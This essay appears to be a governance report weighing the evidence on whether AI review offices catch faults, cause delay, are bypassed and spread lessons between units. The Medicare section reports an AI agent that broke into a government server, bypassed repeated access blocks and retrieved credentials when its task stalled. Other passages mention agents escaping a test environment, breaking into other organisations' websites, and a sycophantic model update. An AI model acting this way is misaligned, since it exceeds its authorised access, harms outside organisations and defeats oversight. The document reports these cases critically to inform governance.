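In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for the following month. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is strong evidence that internal tests can change an expensive decision, even close to launch, although scrutiny of earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents may also have influenced the decision. An office in a company that buys AI would have a harder job, because it usually cannot retrain the model and can only limit it, wait or choose another supplier.

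A required review has no effect if people go ahead without it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022, using the unreleased GPT-4, without the board's approval (Roose, 2024, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*). Microsoft disputed this when the article appeared. Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, also describes a test in India without the board's approval.

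Hagey also reports that OpenAI's directors heard the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but one director asked for the documents and found approval for only one. She could check because approvals were supposed to be in writing. If these accounts are right, the joint board, unlike the retailer's office, did not control a step required for launch, such as issuing payment credentials.

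### Whether the changed decision was right

Even a complete record of refusals would not show that the refusals were correct. Suppose an office reviews 100 systems, ten of which have a serious fault. A skilled reviewer stops eight of the faulty systems and mistakenly stops nine of the 90 sound ones. A careless reviewer also stops 17 systems but chooses them no better than chance.

| | Skilled reviewer | Careless reviewer (average) |
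|---|---|---|
| Systems stopped | 17 | 17 |
| Faulty systems stopped | 8 | 1.7 |
| Sound systems stopped | 9 | 15.3 |
| Faulty systems that go live | 2 | 8.3 |

Both reviewers can report that they stopped 17% of requests. More than half of the skilled reviewer's refusals are mistakes because sound systems are much more common than faulty ones, but the reviews are still worth having if faults are expensive. If a faulty system costs $200,000 and wrongly stopping a sound one costs $20,000, the skilled reviewer saves $1.6 million and wastes $180,000. The careless reviewer saves $340,000 and wastes $306,000, leaving only $34,000 to pay for the reviews.

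An office can follow the systems it approves and see which ones go wrong, but it's harder to learn from refusals because a system that never runs makes no errors to count. Hospitals can partly solve this by running a model in shadow mode before launch and comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients. Hussein and colleagues list shadow mode among the recommendations in published frameworks. A reviewer could ask for this test before refusing a borderline system. It works less well for the retailer's refund agent, which would behave realistically only if customers argued with it.

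The clearest evidence that a change would be right comes from research on systems already in use. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the algorithm that treated cost as a measure of medical need, and calculated that removing its bias would have raised Black patients' share of those picked out for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could tell this was an improvement because they had a separate measure of how ill the patients were. Many pre-deployment reviews lack such a measure, and the necessary tests are also often missing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lists failure to test for bias in particular groups of patients among the main weaknesses it found.

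In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the measured tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release and later called the launch the wrong decision. It then changed its process so that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even if the measured results are good.

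The testers had found the fault, but the review failed because their objection carried too little weight. OpenAI learned of the mistake within days because ChatGPT has a very large number of users, many of whom complained publicly. An employer that approves a biased hiring model would not get that warning, because rejected applicants rarely know how it treated anyone else.

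## Delay, avoidance and the record of older review offices

Even a review that catches faults delays sound systems, which have to wait for it too. Critics of central review say that it slows work and that the delay drives staff to use AI without telling anyone. Surveys of executives broadly support both claims, but few researchers have measured how long the delays last or how much hidden AI use they cause. Older review offices have a longer record, based partly on financial accounts and share prices.

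### How much delay executives report

IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 chief AI officers and similar leaders between April and June 2026, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance delays action on AI (IBM, *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value*, 2026). The figure was 77% in the UK (ITPro, *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*) and 73% in Canada (IBM, *75% of Canadian AI leaders surveyed say their organizations risk falling behind*). Only 100 respondents were British and 67 Canadian, so the margins of error for those countries, about eight and eleven percentage points, are too large to distinguish the three figures.

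A leader who waited a day for a signature and one who waited nine months would both answer yes to this question. Many respondents are also responsible for spreading AI, so they have a reason to see checks as obstacles. Their organisations are slow in other ways too, as 40% said that when performance data showed room for improvement, people discussed it but acted late.

OneTrust, which sells governance software, reports an even higher figure. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports that 96% of OneTrust's respondents said governance, risk or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI initiative. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), OneTrust and Sapio Research questioned 1,200 decision-makers in June and July 2026 about the previous year. The figure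 is high largely because a single affected initiative was enough for a respondent to be counted. If review affected only one initiative in ten, a company with 30 initiatives would still have a 96% chance of at least one such case.

The most common causes of delay in the OneTrust survey were data quality, data access, privacy and security. Some of these delays are justified. If the homeware retailer's refund agent has access to customers' medical notes by mistake, the team should fix this before launch, whether or not the company has an AI governance office. Respondents also named unclear ownership and manual or inconsistent reviews, which an office can cause or fix.

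IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports figures from AvePoint, a company that sells tools for controlling data. Of the 750 leaders surveyed, 86.9% had delayed generative AI deployments because of concerns about data security and governance, by almost six months on average. IDM attributes the delays to gaps in governance, whereas IBM's respondents blamed governance itself. The average doesn't separate time spent waiting for a reviewer from time spent fixing a problem, so it fits either explanation.

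Most managers who want AI initiatives authorised faster also want more effective controls. In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 87% wanted faster authorisation, and 91% of those also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective (Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026)). About 79% of the whole sample therefore wanted both.

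IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) describes another IBM survey, of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. Of these, 56% said they press ahead within agreed risk limits when deployment outpaces governance, and a third said they delay until governance is ready.

IBM's study of AI leaders also suggests that organisations with the power to halt projects can move quickly. It identifies "high-impact" leaders, about a fifth of the sample, whose organisations report stronger results. Of these, 96% stop or cut initiatives that fail to deliver, even when a senior executive sponsors them, compared with 46% of the others. They are also nearly four times as likely to say that they can quickly pause or redirect a running system without disrupting operations. They take eight months to spread successful initiatives across the company, compared with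 13.5 months for the others.

This evidence only modestly supports a gate. IBM defined the group by its results, so its good results partly follow from the definition. The leaders stop projects that fail to deliver business value, which is different from stopping unsafe ones. A leader who judged the refund agent by savings would have no reason to stop it from wrongly refusing refunds.

### How staff and teams avoid review

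In OneTrust's survey of senior decision-makers, 33% said that employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved tools or processes were not available quickly enough. This is the most direct survey evidence that delay causes avoidance, but the respondents know only about the use they have discovered, and they may be guessing at the reason. Staff might also choose an outside tool because it works better or because nobody told them about the rule.

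A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne that they upload company information to an outside AI app despite knowing the security risk, and that "blocking access doesn't work". A faster review might not change this manager's behaviour, because the alternative on offer was a block.

EconoTimes reports an EY survey of 202 senior AI executives in which 98% said their organisation had formal AI governance policies and 47% said it had bypassed its process for an urgent deployment. Some of these bypasses may have been exceptions that a senior person approved and recorded, and others may have been launches that nobody reviewed.

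Avoidance can't explain all the AI that runs without review. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), based on a poll of 500 US technology leaders, reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives operate without formal approval or oversight, though the executives were estimating activity they don't oversee. Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* reports from the same poll that only half of the firms let ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe AI projects. Teams at the other firms may have had no binding review to avoid.

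Interviews in the German public sector show a less open form of avoidance. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials, each from a different agency. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility units have wide authority and can veto projects. Project teams approach them when something changes, such as a new kind of data, and often spend a long time redefining the project before they get approval. Several interviewees called the relationship adversarial. Some said that teams censored themselves and cut a project's scope before they involved the review units.

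Narrowing a system's scope can make it safer or more dangerous. Suppose the retailer's team expects the privacy officer to object to its plans. If the team drops the agent's access to customers' birth dates, the agent works just as well and can leak less data. If the team drops the conversation logs, the privacy review goes faster, but nobody can later find the customers whom the agent wrongly refused. In both cases the reviewer approves a modest proposal, and the records contain no sign that review had any effect.

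The German evidence is limited. All six officials took an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Only one mentioned an AI body with formal authority, so the others were mostly describing older compliance units. The officials also said that projects did better when teams of experts from several departments involved compliance staff in project management from the start.

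van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026), in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a research briefing from MIT, argue that staff adopt generative AI faster than a central reviewer can cope with. Their case study, as summarised in State of AI's *Minimum Viable Governance*, followed a global financial firm for a year and drew on 17 interviews with executives. The firm had a policy backed by its board and committees with different powers for different levels of risk, and unapproved AI use followed anyway. With one firm and no comparison, the case can't establish how much of that use the committees caused. Generative AI was spreading quickly in firms without committees as well.

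Staff also avoid approved AI tools that they don't trust. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* covers a Sapio survey of 1,000 senior leaders and 5,000 employees who use AI or automation at work. It does not name the survey's sponsor. Among the leaders, 40% reported an AI-related compliance or governance issue in the past year, and two-thirds said compliance concerns were slowing the redesign of their workflows. Many employees override the AI's output or redo the work by hand when they can't tell how it reached an answer, and some use AI only to satisfy a company mandate.

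The leaders said process problems contributed to 84% of the incidents. The researchers say this is because companies put AI into workflows designed around people, so checks sit at the wrong point and nobody records how decisions were made. Removing a check would not solve that problem, though moving it might.

A gate can prevent fewer faults than advice if enough teams avoid it. Suppose ten of the systems that the retailer's teams propose have a serious fault, and a gate stops 80% of the faulty systems that reach it. An office that only advises sees all ten, because nobody fears it, and persuades the teams to fix five. The gate prevents eight faults if every team uses it, 5.6 if three of the faulty systems avoid it, and 4.8 if four do, so it does worse than advice once four avoid it. Systems that avoid the gate also miss the inventory and the monitoring, which lowers the break-even point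 further. Nobody has published the real avoidance rate for faulty systems, which may exceed the rate for sound ones because their teams have more to hide.

### Comparing AI with older kinds of review

The record of an older review office is evidence about AI governance only to the extent that the failures it reviewed resemble AI failures. The most important points of comparison are how quickly errors become apparent, whether the organisation can undo them, and who is harmed.

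| What goes wrong | When it usually shows | Can the organisation undo it? | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software release breaks a service | Minutes to days | Usually, by restoring the earlier version | The organisation and its users |
| A project overruns | Weeks to months | Only in part, since the money is gone | The organisation |
| A bank lends too riskily | Years | Rarely | Shareholders, then creditors and sometimes taxpayers |
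| A refund agent refuses honest customers | Often never | Yes, if someone finds the customers | The customers |
| A hiring model is biased | Often never | Rarely | Rejected applicants |

### Outside approval of software changes

Software teams are the best-studied case. The DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA), now part of Google, surveys software professionals about their work, including how long a change takes to reach users, how often their team releases, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail.

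In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim used these surveys to compare approval rules. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or a change advisory board took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly, and their changes failed no less often. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) repeats the book's conclusion that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Teams that relied on review by colleagues did better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no link with performance, which is mildly encouraging for offices that fully review only their top risk tier.

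DORA's *Streamlining change approval* likewise reports no evidence that more formal, external review is associated with fewer failed changes. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA (2019) also found that the best teams were both faster and more stable, so a slower process is not necessarily safer.

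According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them together. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of a fault. A team that releases 20 changes separately can trace any failure to a single change. If it releases them together, the release has a 33% chance of containing at least one fault, and if it fails, engineers have 20 changes to search while the service is down. The expected number of faults is the same either way, but each fault does more damage in the combined release because recovery takes longer.

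These findings come from people describing their own teams at one point in time. Companies with old, fragile systems may both impose a board and release slowly, in which case the board isn't causing the delay. If companies impose boards mainly where failures would otherwise be common, equal failure rates with and without boards could hide a benefit. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly associated with better service availability. Forrester attributes the delays to organisations sending every change to a board regardless of risk.

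According to High Scalability, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined records of about one million changes at financial firms and found that change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they assessed. Some firms' boards rejected none in the whole of 2019. A high approval rate can mean that reviewers approve changes with little scrutiny, or that teams prepare well because they expect the board's questions. A year without a rejection is harder to defend, though a board could still have delayed or altered some of the changes. The regulator also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more successful changes, according to sysdesign-wiki, a set of notes on system design. A board can also prolong an outage if engineers need its approval to reverse a bad release, according to the same notes.

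Much of this applies to routine changes to an AI system. A monthly approval meeting would push the retailer's team to bundle its weekly rewrites of the refund agent's instructions, making faults harder to trace. Scripted tests, a quick check by a colleague and a fast way to restore the old instructions would work better.

DORA didn't test whether outside reviewers reduce the harms that most justify an AI governance office. Its failure rate counts changes that degrade a service and need a fix. An agent could treat customers who write hesitant English worse than others without degrading anything engineers monitor, and every release would count as a success. DORA's outside approvers also often judge somebody else's code from a written description. An AI reviewer who runs 500 past requests through the agent is testing it independently, and DORA's finding doesn't discredit such testing.

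### Do project management offices improve projects?

Although overruns are easy to count, researchers have found it hard to show that project management offices (PMOs) improve projects. In a 2004 survey of project managers, Dai and Wells found no strong link between having a PMO and reported project performance. Performance was more closely linked to standard methods and an archive of past projects. The 500 PMOs that Hobbs and Aubry described in 2007 differed so much that it made little sense to ask whether PMOs in general work. About four in ten respondents said that people in their organisation had seriously questioned the PMO's relevance or existence in recent years.

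Unger, Gemünden and Aubry (2012) later examined these roles separately in 278 project portfolios, which are groups of projects that compete for the same money and staff. Where the office coordinated and controlled the projects, the organisation managed its portfolio better, and better management predicted greater success. This suggests that offices with some power work better than those that only give advice. But the study relied on the judgement of people inside each organisation, and a well-run company may be more willing to give its PMO that power.

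The main lesson of the project management office (PMO) record for AI governance offices is that they may struggle to survive. PMOs have difficulty proving their worth even though project overruns cost the organisation its own money and managers want to know why they happened. AI governance offices are meant to prevent harm that often falls on outsiders and does not appear in the accounts, so they will find it harder to justify their budgets. The PMO studies do not show whether AI governance offices reduce that harm, since none measured effects on customers or staff.

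### Bank risk functions

The best quantitative evidence for an independent review function comes from banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, *Journal of Finance*, 2013) uses an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. The index rises if a bank has a chief risk officer who is a senior executive, is among the best-paid people in the bank and earns a high salary relative to the chief executive. It also rises if the board's risk committee has experienced members and meets often.

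Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index of each bank's risk function strength with its tail risk, measured as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a stronger risk function in one year was also followed by lower tail risk the next year. The link held when they allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it doesn't come only from cautious banks having strong risk functions all along.

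Share prices and loan records make this much stronger evidence than an executive's opinion of a governance programme, but it still doesn't prove cause. A board that decides to take less risk may promote its risk officer and cut its risky lending at the same time, and the lending cuts alone may explain the results.

Other studies suggest that the power of risk officers matters more than the existence of a committee. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns in the crisis than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that setting up a board risk committee did not on average reduce a bank's risk. It argues that a good committee keeps risk at the level the board wants, which may be higher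 or lower than before.

A bad loan can look sound for years, as can a biased hiring model, so someone has to challenge the decision before the results are known. The banking studies are therefore a better guide than DORA's to systems whose errors stay hidden. For the retailer, they support giving the head of the AI governance office seniority and direct access to the board.

Bad loans eventually cost the bank money, so its owners have a reason to pay a risk officer well and listen to them, whereas wrongly refused refunds save the retailer money. Tail risk also measures rare, large losses to the firm, so it suits the danger of an agent with access to payments much better than the danger of one that treats a tenth of its customers badly. An office modelled on a bank's risk function might guard well against the first danger and neglect the second, unless someone outside the firm, such as a regulator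 or a court, makes the firm pay for harm to customers.

### Fast lanes, deadlines and standing approvals

People who defend central review usually concede the delay and blame its design. A small calculation supports them. The invented office that handles 300 requests a year has 1,260 hours of work and one reviewer with 1,500 hours, so the reviewer is busy 84% of the time. That seems comfortable, but requests arrive at irregular times and some reviews take 40 hours. With random arrivals, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

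average wait = (requests per hour × average squared review time) ÷ (2 × share of time the reviewer is free)

Here the wait is (0.2 × 89.7) ÷ (2 × 0.16), or about 56 hours of the reviewer's time. At six hours of review a day, a team with a one-hour request waits more than nine working days. If requests grow by 10%, the wait rises to 130 hours, or about 22 days. Teams can therefore come to hate an office they had tolerated a few months earlier, even if its staff work exactly as before.

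Reordering the work helps more than hurrying it. The table gives the average wait, in hours of the reviewer's time.

| How the office orders its work | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Low tier first, then medium | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| In order of arrival, with half the low-tier requests approved in advance | 39, or none if approved in advance | 39 | 39 |

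With a fast lane, 285 of the 300 requests wait a third as long or less. The other 15 wait about seven working days longer, which is probably acceptable for systems that need a forty-hour review. The fast lane also gives teams a stronger reason to describe a risky system as harmless, because answering the form correctly now means waiting 100 hours instead of ten. The office would have to check more low-tier cases at random to compensate.

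A standing approval lets staff go ahead without a request if they stay within set conditions, much like a standard change in IT. The retailer could approve any tool from a list of suppliers for drafting internal text, provided it holds no customer data. This is the most promising way to address the reason OneTrust's respondents gave for unapproved use, because staff would have an approved tool on the first day. The approval needs an expiry date because suppliers keep adding features.

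Deadlines are risky if a request counts as approved when the office misses one, because the requests approved this way will tend to be the difficult ones, which take longest to review. Passing an overdue request to someone senior, who must decide or explain the delay, is safer. The office should also publish its waiting times, so that arguments about delay can start from figures.

Sending requests through a team's own manager may also shorten the wait. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code, found that this sped up approvals from outside the team. It suggests that other departments respond faster to a manager who has already checked the request. However, a manager with a launch date isn't an independent check, so this step can't replace the review that follows.

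### Automated checks

Vendors go further and argue that oversight makes organisations faster if software does much of it. Optro (2026), which sells governance software, says that automated controls shorten the path from pilot to production. OneTrust (2026) lists in its sales material a planned agent that would classify the risk of each new request and send it to the right reviewer.

In a separate survey of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, and that they deploy 16 times as many agents. If both figures are totals, these organisations had about 95% fewer incidents per agent, which is too large a difference for the controls alone to explain. They may run many trivial agents or count incidents differently. IBM sells AI and consulting, and executives supplied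 the numbers.

*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (EY, 2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Among respondents that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those who said they had these abilities had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. EY notes that this is a correlation. The finding also concerns control of agents that are already running, so it supports limiting what agents can do more than it supports automated approval before launch.

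In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of new products and features. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a change before it went live, checking for harm to privacy, young people and the spread of reliable information. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision with a list of requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

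Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. According to NPR, the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Current and former employees said that reviewers had often found problems the product teams had missed. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff in a memo that automated checks had taken over routine decisions. The cuts therefore removed some of the people who could have taken difficult cases back from the automated system.

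The product team's answers are the weak point in this design. The request form for the retailer's refund agent, for example, was accurate but didn't mention payments. Software can ask about payments as well as an intake officer can, if someone has included the question. It is less likely to notice that an answer is true but misleading, and a team that gets instant decisions can reword its answers until it gets the decision it wants. Meta could detect this by recording every draft of a team's answers and sending a random sample to human reviewers who do not know what the software decided.

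NPR reported one exception to the plan, under which decisions about products and user data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. This might help to test the plan, because researchers with access to Meta's records could compare the faults found after launch inside and outside the EU. European law and a slower release of some features would complicate the comparison, but the same features often launch in both places, and Meta already collects complaints from the users who are harmed.

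## Do lessons from one unit reach the others?

A product team that finds a fault in its own system usually fixes it, whether or not the organisation has an AI governance office. The argument for a central office is that it sees every review and incident, so it can stop a fault found in one unit from recurring in others. The homeware retailer's office did this when the refund agent's double payments led it to find the same weakness in an agent that rebooks deliveries.

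For a lesson from one unit to reach the others, somebody has to detect the fault, report it and work out its cause. The office then has to change a rule or a test, and other units have to use the new version. If each of these five steps succeeds 70% of the time, all five succeed only about 17% of the time. If four steps succeed 90% of the time and the other succeeds 10% of the time, the figure falls to about 7%.

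The number of incidents also limits what an office can learn. The 2,000 technology executives IBM surveyed for its June 2026 study reported an average of 54 AI agent incidents a year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. They rated 17% of these, about nine a year, as high severity because the incidents took more than four hours to contain. Analysing all 54 for ten hours each would take 540 hours, more than a third of one reviewer's year. An office would probably analyse the nine and skip the rest, even though a small fault in one unit can be an early sign of a serious one in another.

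### What executives report after an incident

In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*, 80% of executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those, 40% said their organisation had changed its AI governance policy or frameworks in response, which is a little under a third of the whole sample. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives in September 2026 at organisations with at least 1,000 staff in Europe and the Middle East. The same survey asked executives whether they delay deployment until governance is ready.

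IBM treats the 40% as a sign that governance is lagging. But as Market Business News points out, an organisation that left its policy alone may still have trained its staff, changed its software or relied on existing controls. After the double refunds, the retailer fixed its agent and added a shared test without rewriting any policy, so it might well have counted among the other 60%. Sometimes the existing rule is sound but somebody broke it, and the organisation needs to enforce it. Other companies add a paragraph to their policy but never check their other systems for the same fault.

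The survey leaves out incidents that never reached senior leaders, which are presumably the majority. It also counts each organisation once, however many incidents it had, so a company that changed its policy after one of ten incidents looks the same as a company that learned from all ten. Organisations that had their incident in September had little time to change anything before they answered. IBM's announcement gives no figures on whether the same fault came back or whether other units heard about it.

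Some of the remaining answers suggest why a lesson might not reach other units. The chief information or technology officer was the role most often named as responsible for harm done by agents, at only 17%. More than half of the organisations (54%) govern agents and generative AI tools under separate frameworks, so a lesson from a chatbot may not reach the people who write the rules for agents. Only 21% continuously monitor the AI risks of outside suppliers, so the others may learn late about a fault in a model they share with many companies.

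### What happened to lessons from projects

PMOs have tried to pass on lessons for decades, and the research on their efforts is discouraging. Von Zedtwitz (2002), in *Organizational Learning Through Post-Project Reviews in R&D*, found that only one research project in five was reviewed after it ended. Williams (2008), in *How Do Organizations Learn Lessons From Projects—And Do They?*, surveyed project managers, and about six in ten said their organisation had a formal procedure for learning lessons. Only about one in eight of these, or roughly 7% of all respondents, said their organisation followed the procedure closely.

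Recording a lesson doesn't mean that anyone will use it. Newell and colleagues (2006), in *Sharing Knowledge Across Projects*, found that teams tended to record what they had achieved but not how or why, which is what other teams need. People who wanted help asked colleagues they knew and seldom searched the database. Even at NASA, where mistakes can destroy spacecraft and kill crews, the inspector general reported in 2012 that project managers rarely consulted the agency's lessons database or added to it, although NASA's rules required them to.

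Lessons may spread even when a database goes unused, because engineers can share them in conversations that leave no record. Dai and Wells also found a link between project archives and reported performance, which suggests that some archives help. Still, when lessons fail to spread, it is mostly because teams never review their work or because later teams never look at the records. PMOs may be organised in a way that encourages this. In the studies that Monteiro compared, PMO functions include a lessons database twice as often as the post-project reviews that would fill it.

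An AI governance office can turn many lessons into shared tests, as the retailer's office did after the double refunds, which gives it one advantage over a PMO. Other lessons can't be turned into tests, such as those from a launch where an executive ignored a reviewer's warning because the date was already public.

### How many hospital incidents lead to a change

An audit of US hospitals followed incidents through most of the five steps. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department had doctors examine the medical records of a sample of older patients and identify events that had harmed them. The auditors then asked the hospitals what they had done about each event.

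| Stage | Events | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed a patient, according to the doctors | 293 | |
| Staff reported it to the hospital's system | 40 | 14% |
| The hospital investigated | 28 | 70% |
| The hospital changed a policy or practice | 5 | 18% |

This is stronger evidence than a survey of executives, because the count of 293 events didn't depend on what hospital staff noticed or admitted. Staff often hadn't reported an event because they didn't consider it reportable. Not every event called for a change, since doctors in the same programme of audits judged only 44% of such events preventable. That would still be about 130 preventable events, compared with five changes. The figures don't cover whether other hospitals, or even other wards, adopted those five changes.

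The two weak steps need different remedies. If staff had reported all 293 events, and the same shares of reports had been investigated and led to changes, the hospitals would have made about 37 changes instead of five. They would also have had to carry out 205 investigations instead of 28. If an AI governance office persuaded everyone to report but had no more people to analyse the reports, those shares would probably fall.

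Reporting AI errors could be even harder, because a wrongly refused refund seldom leaves as clear a trace as an injury does in a medical record.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI opened non-public files on a website of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The agent ran on an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. Its task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the server behind the public statistics page (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. It reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks (AI Incident Database, Incident 1707).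 OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

The dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
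| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Detection took longest, at up to 54 days, but OpenAI then waited 29 days to tell the organisation that could fix the weakness. In that time, anyone else who found it could have used it. The first email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, but the company's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Between the email and the statement, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated the earlier assurance and called the incident "low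 impact".

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it "should have handled our response better". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he described the lesson as "better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice of breaches, regular updates, more monitoring during training and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025. Regular updates matter as much as speed, because an early notice can be wrong, as the one about credentials was.

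One part of the process did work as supporters of a central office would hope, because a fault in one place led to a wider search. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI searched billions of earlier runs for other organisations its agents had affected. The search found the Medicare access, but only after the harm had happened.

It is less clear whether an earlier warning could have prevented the Medicare access. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by late May, about three weeks before that access, an internal team had noticed that agents in a test of hacking skills had reached the open internet. OpenAI has since said that early signals could have triggered an earlier response to the Hugging Face attack. But the agents in May escaped from a closed test environment, whereas the Medicare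 agent was supposed to look things up online, so a stronger barrier around the test environment wouldn't have stopped it. Passing on the broader lesson that agents may break in when they meet an obstacle might have prevented the access.

The Medicare access was one of several similar incidents. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that agents also accessed Securities and Exchange Commission and Commerce Department websites without authorisation that summer. The two agencies say this exposed no private data. Agents also posted 53 images from users' accounts on image-sharing sites, according to Lidovky.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje*. This happened before OpenAI tightened the safeguards in its research environment in August. The company can't yet give a full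 count because it expects its review of past activity to take months. Better monitoring could itself raise the number of recorded incidents.

Lessons also travelled slowly inside the Australian government. The AI Safety Institute, set up in early 2026, would be a natural place to warn other agencies about agents that break into websites. It heard nine days after OpenAI's email, and only after a minister's office asked whether anyone had contacted it. The agency's security chief said his staff had focused on verifying and fixing the weakness, which was reasonable for his unit but left nobody with the job of telling the others. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, had earlier found the agency's procedures for responding to cyber incidents only partly effective. The agency had agreed to ten recommendations, but the email still went unseen for about 36 hours.

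OpenAI has said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour by AI systems, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Australia intends to create one, and its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). An AI governance office could similarly exempt teams that quickly report a near miss from an automatic forty-hour review. Serious faults would still need the full review, or teams could use early reports to avoid it.

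### Whether a shared lesson has prevented repeats

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports on 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The units adopted a short set of precautions for inserting tubes into large veins, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic. Their average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use within 18 months.

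The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how much of the improvement came from the programme. When English hospitals ran a similar programme in stages, infections fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days in adult units. But *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) found that units still waiting to join were improving at much the same rate as those that had joined. The precautions may have spread before the programme reached those units, or infections may have been falling for other reasons. Either way, the whole fall can't be attributed to the programme itself.

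Incident reporting has weaker support than these precautions. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* They found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change procedures, but little evidence that harm to patients then fell.

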